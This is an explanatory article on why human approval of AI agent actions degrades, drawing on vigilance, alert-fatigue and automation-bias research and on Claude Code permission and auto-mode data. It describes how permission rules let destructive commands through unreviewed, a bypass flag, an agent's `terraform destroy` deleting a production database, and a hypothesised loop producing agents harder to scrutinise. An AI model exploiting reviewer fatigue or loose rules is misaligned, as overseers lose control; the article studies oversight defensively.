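# When human review of AI decisions becomes a formality: approval without reading, reviewer fatigue and the rising cost of escalation

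## What a human review step is supposed to do

In human review of automated decisions, a computer system sends some of its decisions or proposed actions to a person, who approves or refuses them. People often call this keeping a "human in the loop". Banks use it for payments that fraud software has flagged, and hospitals for scans that software has already read. Software companies use it for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and editing files. The purpose is to prevent harm the system would otherwise cause. Whether review does so depends largely on what the person does in the few seconds before answering, and the usual records include very little about this.

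### One request from start to finish

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a useful example because its documentation covers every stage. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a bug. It changes some code and then proposes to run the project's tests with `npm test`. Before running the command, Claude Code checks it against three sets of rules. According to Anthropic, it applies the first rule that matches, starting with "deny" rules, which block the command, then "ask" rules, which send it to a person, and finally "allow" rules, which let it run without review.

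In this case no allow rule covers the command, so Claude Code stops. The developer sees a one-line description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, the words "This command requires approval" and a question about whether to proceed. The answers can include yes, yes without being asked again about commands of this form, and no. The command runs if the developer answers yes, while a plain no blocks it and ends the agent's turn. The program around the language model enforces the answer, so nothing the model writes can override it.

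If the company has switched on logging, Claude Code then writes an entry. According to Anthropic, the entry records the time, the tool, an identifier for the call, "accept" or "reject", and whether the answer came from a person or was automatic. Administrators can add the text of the command. Human approval was the usual routine until August 2026, when an automated checker took over most of these approvals on Anthropic's main subscription plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

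In an *escalation*, an automated system sends a case or a proposed action to a person for a decision. Claude Code halted at an *approval gate*, a point where the system stops until a person approves or refuses. A *false alarm* is a harmless case that the system escalates or blocks, so the request to run the tests was, strictly speaking, a false alarm.

*Rubber-stamping* means approving a request without an examination that could have led to refusal. Speed alone does not prove it, since a developer who recognises `npm test` and approves it within a second may well have examined it. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests, whatever the psychological cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the phrase for people who no longer pay close attention to what they approve.

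The *base rate* is the share of escalated cases that ought to be refused, and the *detection rate* is the share of those cases that the reviewer does refuse. Which cases ought to be refused is a matter of judgement. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer marked 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Overall agreement was 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but an organisation has to decide whose standard applies before it can measure its base rate.

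### Approving in advance and watching

The developer at the approval prompt is in a different position from someone who watches an agent work and can interrupt it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approver to a gate and the watcher to a switch. The process produces no output without the approver's contribution, whereas a watched system runs by default and the watcher can prevent, change or override what it does. The approver is commonly described as "in the loop" and the watcher as "on the loop".

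The scale of automation levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 places approval and veto next to each other. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts automatically. Baum and Laux argue that this is a difference in kind, which the scale presents as one more increment. A single machine can use both arrangements. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The same car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

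An approval gate protects better than monitoring when the reviewer is absent. The agent waits for approval, which delays the work, whereas a monitored agent carries on with nobody watching. But a gate doesn't protect against a reviewer who stays at the desk and approves requests without reading them, and it produces far more requests to approve, since every action it covers needs an answer.

Baum and Laux go further and hold that the human oversight European law requires for high-risk AI belongs to the watcher's role. On their account, a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. This is partly a matter of terminology, since they allow one person to hold both roles. But whatever the roles are called, being necessary to a process doesn't give a person any particular ability to notice that it has gone wrong.

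*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a cycle in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and then monitors again. A radiologist follows this cycle when they override a system's wrong reading of a scan and report the pattern of errors to its developers. A yes-or-no prompt reduces the whole cycle to one keystroke. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseer of an AI agent is normally also the user, who wants the task finished, and they warn that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

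### What has to go right

A review can prevent harm only if the harmful decision reaches the reviewer. The reviewer needs the information, time and skill to recognise it, and the freedom to reject it. The rejection then has to take effect before the harm occurs.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arrive at a similar list. They start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and conclude that the person needs causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay focused on the task) and intentions that fit the role. All four requirements apply to a reviewer who already has the case, but whether a case reaches a reviewer depends on how the system sorts cases.

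Rules that decide which commands need review can let a dangerous one through unnoticed. Claude Code's rules match the text of a command, and some commands exist only to run other commands. A developer who allows everything beginning with `devbox run`, which starts programs inside a development environment, also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the contents of the current folder. That command runs without a prompt, so the reviewer has no chance to stop it.

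Giving reviewers the information they need is harder than it looks, because a prompt can be accurate and still leave out the one fact that matters. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes an example from February 2026. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers. Terraform uses a "state file" to track what exists, and Grigorev had left his on an old computer. Without it, the agent created duplicate resources, and he asked it to clean them up.

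While it did so, he copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one describing his live course platform, and he did not notice. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`. "That looked logical", he wrote, and he let it go ahead. The command deleted a database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with the backups he could see. Amazon restored the database about a day later.

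Grigorev was watching, and the agent didn't need his approval to run the command. But a prompt showing the words `terraform destroy` would probably have changed nothing, because he had already read those words and found them reasonable. He had the authority to stop the command but didn't know that the state file had changed. He now reads through each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself instead of letting the agent do it.

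Reviewers can also miss available evidence because they don't look for it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of tests aimed at the particular fault, so they missed defects that produced no visible error, yet they were confident. Time limits also weaken review. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and a split second may be too short to press an override button.

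They use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only appear to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or giving an answer that the workplace disregards by default. A refusal can also come too late. If an agent has already done something irreversible before asking for approval, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". A delay alone does not make a refusal too late. According to Baum and Laux, decisions that a system holds overnight for release after a morning check can still be corrected, because none of them has taken effect yet.

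Suppose a harmful command has run, and someone opens the log to find out why. The entry contains "accept" and a code for a one-time approval by the user. It is the same whether the developer approved the command without reading it, read it carefully but lacked the crucial fact, or saw the danger but had orders never to hold up the agent. A harmless command that someone approved after proper thought also leaves this entry.

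A command that never reached the developer is logged with a different source, "config", but so is every routine command that the rules allow, and the entry doesn't show which rule or setting was responsible. Only a refusal that failed to take effect would stand out. Claude Code writes a separate result entry when a command has run, but not when a call is rejected, so a "reject" followed by a result with the same identifier would show that the refusal had failed.

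Claude Code can optionally record how long each call waited for a permission decision, which gives slightly more evidence of how the reviewer behaved. A half-second wait on a long, unfamiliar command suggests that the reviewer didn't read it properly. A two-minute wait is ambiguous, because the reviewer could have been reading carefully or away from the desk.

### What one review is worth

The simplest rule for when to review comes from the standard cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies to answers from AI systems: send a case to review when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it would prevent. If review costs a fifth of the loss, a 30% chance of a fault justifies it. If review costs two fifths, it does not. The rule assumes that review always prevents the loss. Without that assumption, and with mistakes in the other direction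 counted too, the value of one review is:

**base rate × detection rate × loss avoided − staff time − cost of wrong refusals**

In symbols, *V* = *p* × *d* × *L* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *w*, where *f* is the share of harmless cases the reviewer refuses and *w* is what each such refusal costs.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which deals with software that reads financial documents, reaches nearly the same result by comparing expected losses. Accepting an item unreviewed has an expected loss of *pL*. Reviewing it costs *c* and leaves a probability of error *r*, so the expected loss is *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *r* + *c*/*L*. If the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors and adds none, *r* equals *p*(1 − *d*), and the condition becomes *pdL* > *c*. If the reviewer catches no errors, *r*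 equals *p*, and review isn't worthwhile however large the loss *L* is.

Without the term for wrong refusals, the formula would favor a checker who rejects everything, since, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) observes, such a checker detects every error. Reviewers also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated this by sending a system's doubtful cases to a reviewer who erred at a fixed rate. Without review, 92.7% of decisions were correct. A reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised that to 93.6%, while one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

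In an invented example, one of every 100 escalated requests would cause $1,000 of damage. The reviewer spends a minute on each request, at $60 an hour, and wrongly refuses five of the 99 harmless ones. Each wrong refusal costs $10 in lost work.

| Reviewer, per 100 requests | Loss avoided | Staff time | Wrong refusals | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each one, catches 80% of bad cases | $800 | $100 | $50 | +$650 |
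| Reads each one, catches 20% | $200 | $100 | $50 | +$50 |
| Reads each one, catches none | $0 | $100 | $50 | −$150 |
| Approves everything in five seconds | $0 | $8 | $0 | −$8 |

The review breaks even at a detection rate of 15%. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among the prompts, which is slightly below that. The break-even point would be lower if each bad case caused a larger loss, and higher if bad cases were rarer. As the detection rate approaches zero, the size of the loss stops mattering, because the review prevents almost none of it and still has the same costs.

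In the bottom row of the table, rubber-stamping costs only $8 per 100 requests, so it will rarely look like waste in a budget, but the $1,000 of damage still happens. The formula also leaves out what may be the largest harm. An organisation that trusts its gate may give the agent wider powers than it would if there were no gate.

In practice, the same few people answer a stream of requests. So far we have treated the detection rate and the burden of a review as fixed, as if each request arrived alone and went to a fresh reviewer. We still need to ask what lowers the detection rate and how much burden one more escalation adds, counting the reviewer's time and the delay and loss of scrutiny it causes for all the other cases.

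## Why people stop reading repeated requests

Psychologists were measuring falling detection rates long before there were AI agents to supervise. Four of the causes they studied matter for reviewers: attention declines over a long watch, people miss targets that rarely appear, they stop responding to warnings they have seen many times, and they defer to a machine's advice even when their own judgement is better. All four could affect one reviewer in a single afternoon, but they are worth separating because a rest break should help with some and do almost nothing about others.

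### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more signals the longer they watched, despite extensive training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

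The "Clock Test" that Mackworth published in 1948 was extremely dull. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it.

Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments found an even earlier decline. According to the National Academies' review, it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Participants who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered fully.

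Mackworth also tried two variations. In one, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, their performance rose sharply, recovering some of what they had lost. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone, and Mackworth told participants to expect more skips while it was there. This made no difference, which is evidence against relying on a stern briefing to fix inattention.

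Clicking through hundreds of approval requests, of which 1% are bad, is fairly close to doing the Clock Test. One difference is that a reviewer at an approval gate can't miss a request by not looking up, as the airmen could miss a signal.

### Targets that hardly ever appear

Mackworth studied how detection changes over time. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used a search task modelled on baggage screening to study how it changes with the base rate, the share of images that contain a target. *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013) reports that participants in the 2005 study missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

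Wolfe's team thought that people who keep answering "nothing there" begin to end each search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their last answer, and found that in many of the misses, people had seen the target but had already pressed the key for "no". People make a similar mistake when they click "yes" before reading a dialog box.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The two rates can be compared because the images were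 the same, but they don't measure how many cancers that hospital misses, since the researchers picked the cases for the study.

Whether people miss a target seems to depend more on how rare that kind of target is than on how rare targets are overall. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If this also holds for people reviewing AI agents, they may miss harmful actions even when harm overall is fairly common, because an agent can do damage in many ways, each rarer than damage in general.

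Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the effect of making targets more common without telling participants. Students searched for a letter among similar shapes. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. They scored only the ordinary displays, where detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4% in an experiment with 81 students. Feedback on the extra displays did not significantly change the gain, so Becker and colleagues attribute most of it to students believing that targets were more common.

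In their eye-tracking experiment, students looked at about as many items as before (16.8 of 24, against 16.5), but they looked first at items resembling the target they had been seeing often. In another experiment, a target that never appeared in the extra displays gained nothing. This suggests that a low expectation affects where people look while they are still searching, as well as making them stop early.

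### Warnings that doctors have seen before

*Habituation* is a declining response to something a person encounters repeatedly. Its best-studied workplace setting is medicine, where software interrupts doctors with warnings about drug interactions and reminders about overdue tests, then records how they respond. In this research, a doctor who "accepts" an alert acts on the warning, and one who "overrides" it proceeds anyway. Overriding an alert is therefore the counterpart of approving an agent's request. Studies have found override rates from 49% to 96%, and many of those overrides were clinically appropriate.

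Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why doctors override so many alerts. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect with repeated exposure. Their data covered 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians around New York over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

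Clinicians who got one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats (the same reminder for the same patient in the same year) was associated with a further 10% drop in that likelihood. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference. About a quarter of reminders and nearly a third of drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 52% if they had accepted it.

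These comparisons are between clinicians, so they don't show whether one person's responses change as alerts pile up. Clinicians who get more reminders may also differ in other ways, as one odd result suggests. Clinicians who received more *drug* alerts accepted more reminders, and Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured feature of the patients explains it. They also cite an earlier review that found no relation, across studies, between the volume of alerts and the share overridden.

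The paper found little evidence of desensitisation in its own data. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak followed by a fall, and patients who came in late in the season had probably already had the injection. But the paper also cites an experiment by Embi and Leonard, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders is a small sample, and responses to the recruitment alerts started from a much higher level, so they had further to fall. I think desensitisation does occur in some cases in this setting, but is far from automatic.

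Newer reviews mostly find that the benefits of alerts don't justify the attention they take. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed, and in some hospitals staff ignored alarms or switched them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than nurses who got fewer than 10. The nurses rated themselves at a single point in time, so the study can't show whether the higher number of alerts came before the lower vigilance and more frequent overrides.

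Interviews show something the counts miss, which is that people can stop reading alerts for reasons other than fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a clinician explains dismissing an alert that appears on opening a patient's chart: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". The alert may be correct, but it arrives while the clinician is thinking about something else. Another participant had stopped reading a set of useless alerts but reported no fatigue from them, because nobody relied on them.

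### Taking the machine's word for it

An alert interrupts someone who already has a plan, but an AI system that offers an answer also supplies the plan, and the reviewer has to find a reason to depart from it. *Automation bias*, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of how much wrong AI suggestions reduce accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists'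 accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

In that experiment the error rate stayed fairly steady once the errors began. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people would notice a system getting worse. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

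The researchers then lowered the share of correct recommendations over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half first classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Psychologists call this second procedure *cognitive forcing*, and the researchers expected it to help people override bad advice.

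Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block, which was below the AI's own accuracy, and 58% correct in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer there was an override. The detection rate was therefore 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, people who judged first got 52% right, against 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first. The judge-first group's initial answers showed no significant loss of accuracy across the four blocks, so they could still hear what they had heard at the start. But in the later blocks their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones, because they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

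After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Participants' confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

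The trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The last block changed two things at once, the order of the blocks never varied, and each group had only 24 people. Real doctors also have a patient in front of them. The trial is still decent evidence that judging first can't be relied on to fix the problem.

### Tired, or used to it?

Two explanations recur across most of these experiments. The first is that reviewers get tired, because careful reading takes effort. The second is that they learn to expect harmless requests, so they see no reason to read the next one carefully even when they could.

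A short calculation shows how quickly such an expectation can form. Suppose a reviewer starts with no idea what share *θ* of requests are bad, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a "uniform prior"). For a given *θ*, the chance that *n* requests in a row are harmless is (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. Weighting each possible *θ* by that chance and taking the average gives:

**chance that the next request is bad = ∫ *θ*(1 − *θ*)ⁿ d*θ* ÷ ∫ (1 − *θ*)ⁿ d*θ* = 1/(*n* + 2)**

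Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The upper one equals 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) and the lower one 1/(*n* + 1). The estimate is 50% before the first request, about 8% after ten harmless ones and 1% after 98.

An even chance that the first request is bad is an unrealistic starting estimate, but the starting estimate soon stops mattering. A reviewer who begins at 10%, as if they had already seen one bad request in ten, is at 0.9% after the same 98 good requests. For the reviewer who began at even odds, one bad request after that run raises the estimate only from 1% to about 2%. This fits the point in *detecting rare targets*, from CREST, a British security research centre, that expectations build up slowly and that long-term history influences people more than recent trials or predictions about what is coming. It may also be why Mackworth's danger zone had no effect.

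A reviewer who approves a bad request and never hears about the damage will remember the request as harmless. If 1% of requests are bad and the reviewer catches half of them but never learns of the rest, the rate will look like 0.5%. The reviewer then has even less reason to read closely, and may catch even fewer bad requests.

A reviewer can stop reading requests without being irrational. In the earlier invented example, careful reading costs about $1.50 a request ($1 of time and 50 cents in wrong refusals) and saves an average of $800 when a request is bad. Reading is therefore no longer worth the cost once the estimated chance of a bad request falls below about 1 in 530, which happens after about 530 harmless requests in a row. This reasoning is weak because it assumes that the next request comes from the same mix as the previous ones. If an agent runs tests all morning and then starts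 working on the production database, the reviewer's experience with the test requests is a poor guide to the new ones.

Tiredness and expectation should respond differently when an organisation changes the work:

| Change | If reviewers are tired | If reviewers expect nothing bad |
|---|---|---|
| A rest break | Scrutiny recovers, then declines again | Little effect, since they remember the harmless requests |
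| Fewer requests, same share of bad ones | Scrutiny improves | Little effect, apart from slower learning |
| Fewer requests, with harmless ones removed | Scrutiny improves | Scrutiny improves, because bad ones are now a larger share |
| More varied requests | Some relief from monotony | Helps only if the differences show which requests are dangerous |

Mackworth found that half an hour's rest restored performance completely, which suggests that tiredness caused the decline. But the telephone message also improved performance sharply, without any rest. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) likewise found that motivation reduces misses of rare targets, so people evidently make less effort than they still could.

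The mammography study supports expectation over tiredness as the explanation. Radiologists missed far fewer cancers when they read 100 cases in one session than when they met an extra one or two a week, even though the session should have been more tiring. They may have tried harder because they were taking part in a study, but if tiredness were the only cause, they would have missed more. Ancker's finding that repeats mattered and patient numbers didn't also fits expectation better. The heart-sound trial's results are hard to explain by tiredness because the initial answers were so steady.

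Some evidence fits both explanations, that people get too many requests to read and that too few of the requests are worth reading. After one hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, but removing useless alerts both reduces the workload and raises the share of alerts worth reading. To separate the two effects, a hospital would have to cut alerts at random, which it is unlikely to do because some of the alerts it cut could be ones that protect patients.

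Expectation partly explains even the classic vigilance decline. Researchers split detection into *sensitivity*, how well a person tells signals from everything else, and the *criterion*, how much evidence they want before reporting a signal. According to the National Academies' review, many studies found that sensitivity stayed steady over a watch while the criterion became stricter, perhaps because participants had learned how rare signals were. They made fewer reports, both correct and false.

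Sensitivity does fall when signals are faint, when events come quickly, or when the task loads memory. A faster stream of events lowers detection even if the share of signals stays the same, so expectations about how common signals are can't explain the drop. Checking an agent's commands quickly while remembering what it did ten steps ago seems much like these tasks, although the vigilance experiments used much simpler material.

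The evidence on variety is mixed. Watching several displays at once made the decline worse in one well-known experiment and nearly eliminated it in others. Becker's students improved only on the kind of target they had been seeing more often, so changing the colour or wording of a prompt probably won't help much for long.

Expectation seems to explain more when requests arrive a few at a time over weeks, as they do in a clinic, while tiredness seems to explain more when someone faces a fast stream of them for half an hour or longer. The phrase "approval fatigue" is therefore slightly misleading, because it makes rest sound like the obvious treatment. A well-rested reviewer who has approved 500 harmless requests may still not read the next one.

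### Losing the ability to check

Both explanations assume that reviewers would recognise a bad request if they read it, but they may lose this ability over months or years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skill and awareness of the situation, and so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. The system takes over the routine cases that used to give operators practice and leaves them the difficult, unusual ones.

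Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, raise the same worry about doctors who use AI stethoscopes. They think doctors could keep their skill by comparing the machine's reading with what they hear themselves. The judge-first group in the heart-sound trial did something similar. It didn't improve their answers that day, but Schlicker and colleagues note that it might preserve diagnostic skill over time, an effect their experiment could not measure.

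Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's point to AI agents and make it stronger, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reports no new experiment, but they cite other people's studies showing that heavy users of AI often think less critically about its output, and that experts over-rely on it too. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents, for instance, treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

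Their slogan is an inference from this. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and reduced brain connectivity in essay writers is not a direct measure of a reviewer's ability to spot a dangerous command. The studies of developers show that they take shortcuts, but people can take shortcuts without losing the skill to do the job properly. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that followed people overseeing agents for months and found that they caught fewer errors by the end. The claim is plausible, and older research on automation gives it some support, but nobody has measured the effect in people overseeing agents the way Mackworth measured it in people watching the clock.

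The paper rejects the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and needs the user to authorise its actions. It adds that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. That is a good reason not to count on adaptation, though it doesn't show that adaptation will fail.

Their most speculative argument concerns training. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, training may produce agents whose plans are smoother and harder to question, even if no developer intends it. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely, and each round of approvals would be worse evidence than the last. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential"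 and give no example of a deployed agent that has gone through it. They propose looking for it by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue.

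## How people answer permission requests from AI agents

Most of the evidence about people supervising AI agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents at scale. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface. Programmers can read the commands they approve, so they should be better able than most people to spot a bad one.

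### What the prompt shows, and how people turn it off

The request to run `npm test` in the earlier example was short and familiar, but many requests are long and unfamiliar. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a permission prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had been asked to replace one word in a file. Codex proposed a chain of shell commands to check that the file existed, make the replacement and search for the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite other files just as easily. A short command can be equally hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs the code in `setup.py`, which the prompt doesn't show.

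How often prompts appear depends on the product. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before editing project files, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Claude Code normally runs read-only commands, such as `ls` to list files, without asking. Even so, Anthropic says users face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

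The mildest way to get fewer prompts from Claude Code is to answer "yes, and don't ask again". For a shell command, according to Anthropic's documentation, this saves a rule that covers commands of the same form in every later session on that project. Developers can also write broader rules, or press Shift+Tab until they reach auto mode, in which an automated checker reviews commands instead of the developer. Anthropic notes that this switch needs no confirmation. The most drastic option is to start Claude Code with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which removes the prompts without replacing them with another check.

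By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands, according to a post by Anthropic, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear from the post whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly any action.

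A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed. Anthropic's broadest figure is that 62% of users have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This is less informative because it groups people who removed every check with people who were tired of approving `npm test`.

People also use automatic approval more as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

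That may be right, but the most common reasons for interrupting were that the agent needed missing information or corrections (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither reason shows that these users would stop a destructive command in time. Also, people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so part of the change may have happened because other users left.

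### A dangerous command in every session

Usage data can't show how many bad requests people miss, because nobody knows how many there were. One solution is to add a *planted case*, a request known to be bad, and see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic used this method in the experiment with 1,053 paid testers mentioned earlier, which it published in August 2026. It hired the testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

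Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode on the same commands. It published the totals and two of the four inner figures below, and the other two are calculated by subtraction.

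| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

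Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The fall looks like approval fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses. If testers had kept refusing at their early rate, they would have caught about 180 commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 870. They may have approved so many even early on because they brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, or because they saw little reason to protect a test environment.

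Late in a session, the testers refused 5% of dangerous commands, close to the 3% of permission requests that Claude Code's ordinary users reject. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests. If they did so about as often as ordinary users reject requests, they were by then hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

It is less certain that the prompts caused the fall. The post doesn't explain how the researchers chose when to make the swap. Testers who get through 50 prompts may click faster than the others, or have an agent that often asks about trivial things. If these testers saw the dangerous command later on average, detection would fall as the number of prompts rose, even if no individual became less careful.

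The setting probably made the overall rate lower than it would be on real projects. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved deleting a folder may have read the prompt and decided, correctly, that nothing of value would be lost. But some testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation.

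Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that stops less often is a more attractive product. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The post describes the planted commands only as "clearly dangerous", so outsiders can't judge how easy they were to recognise.

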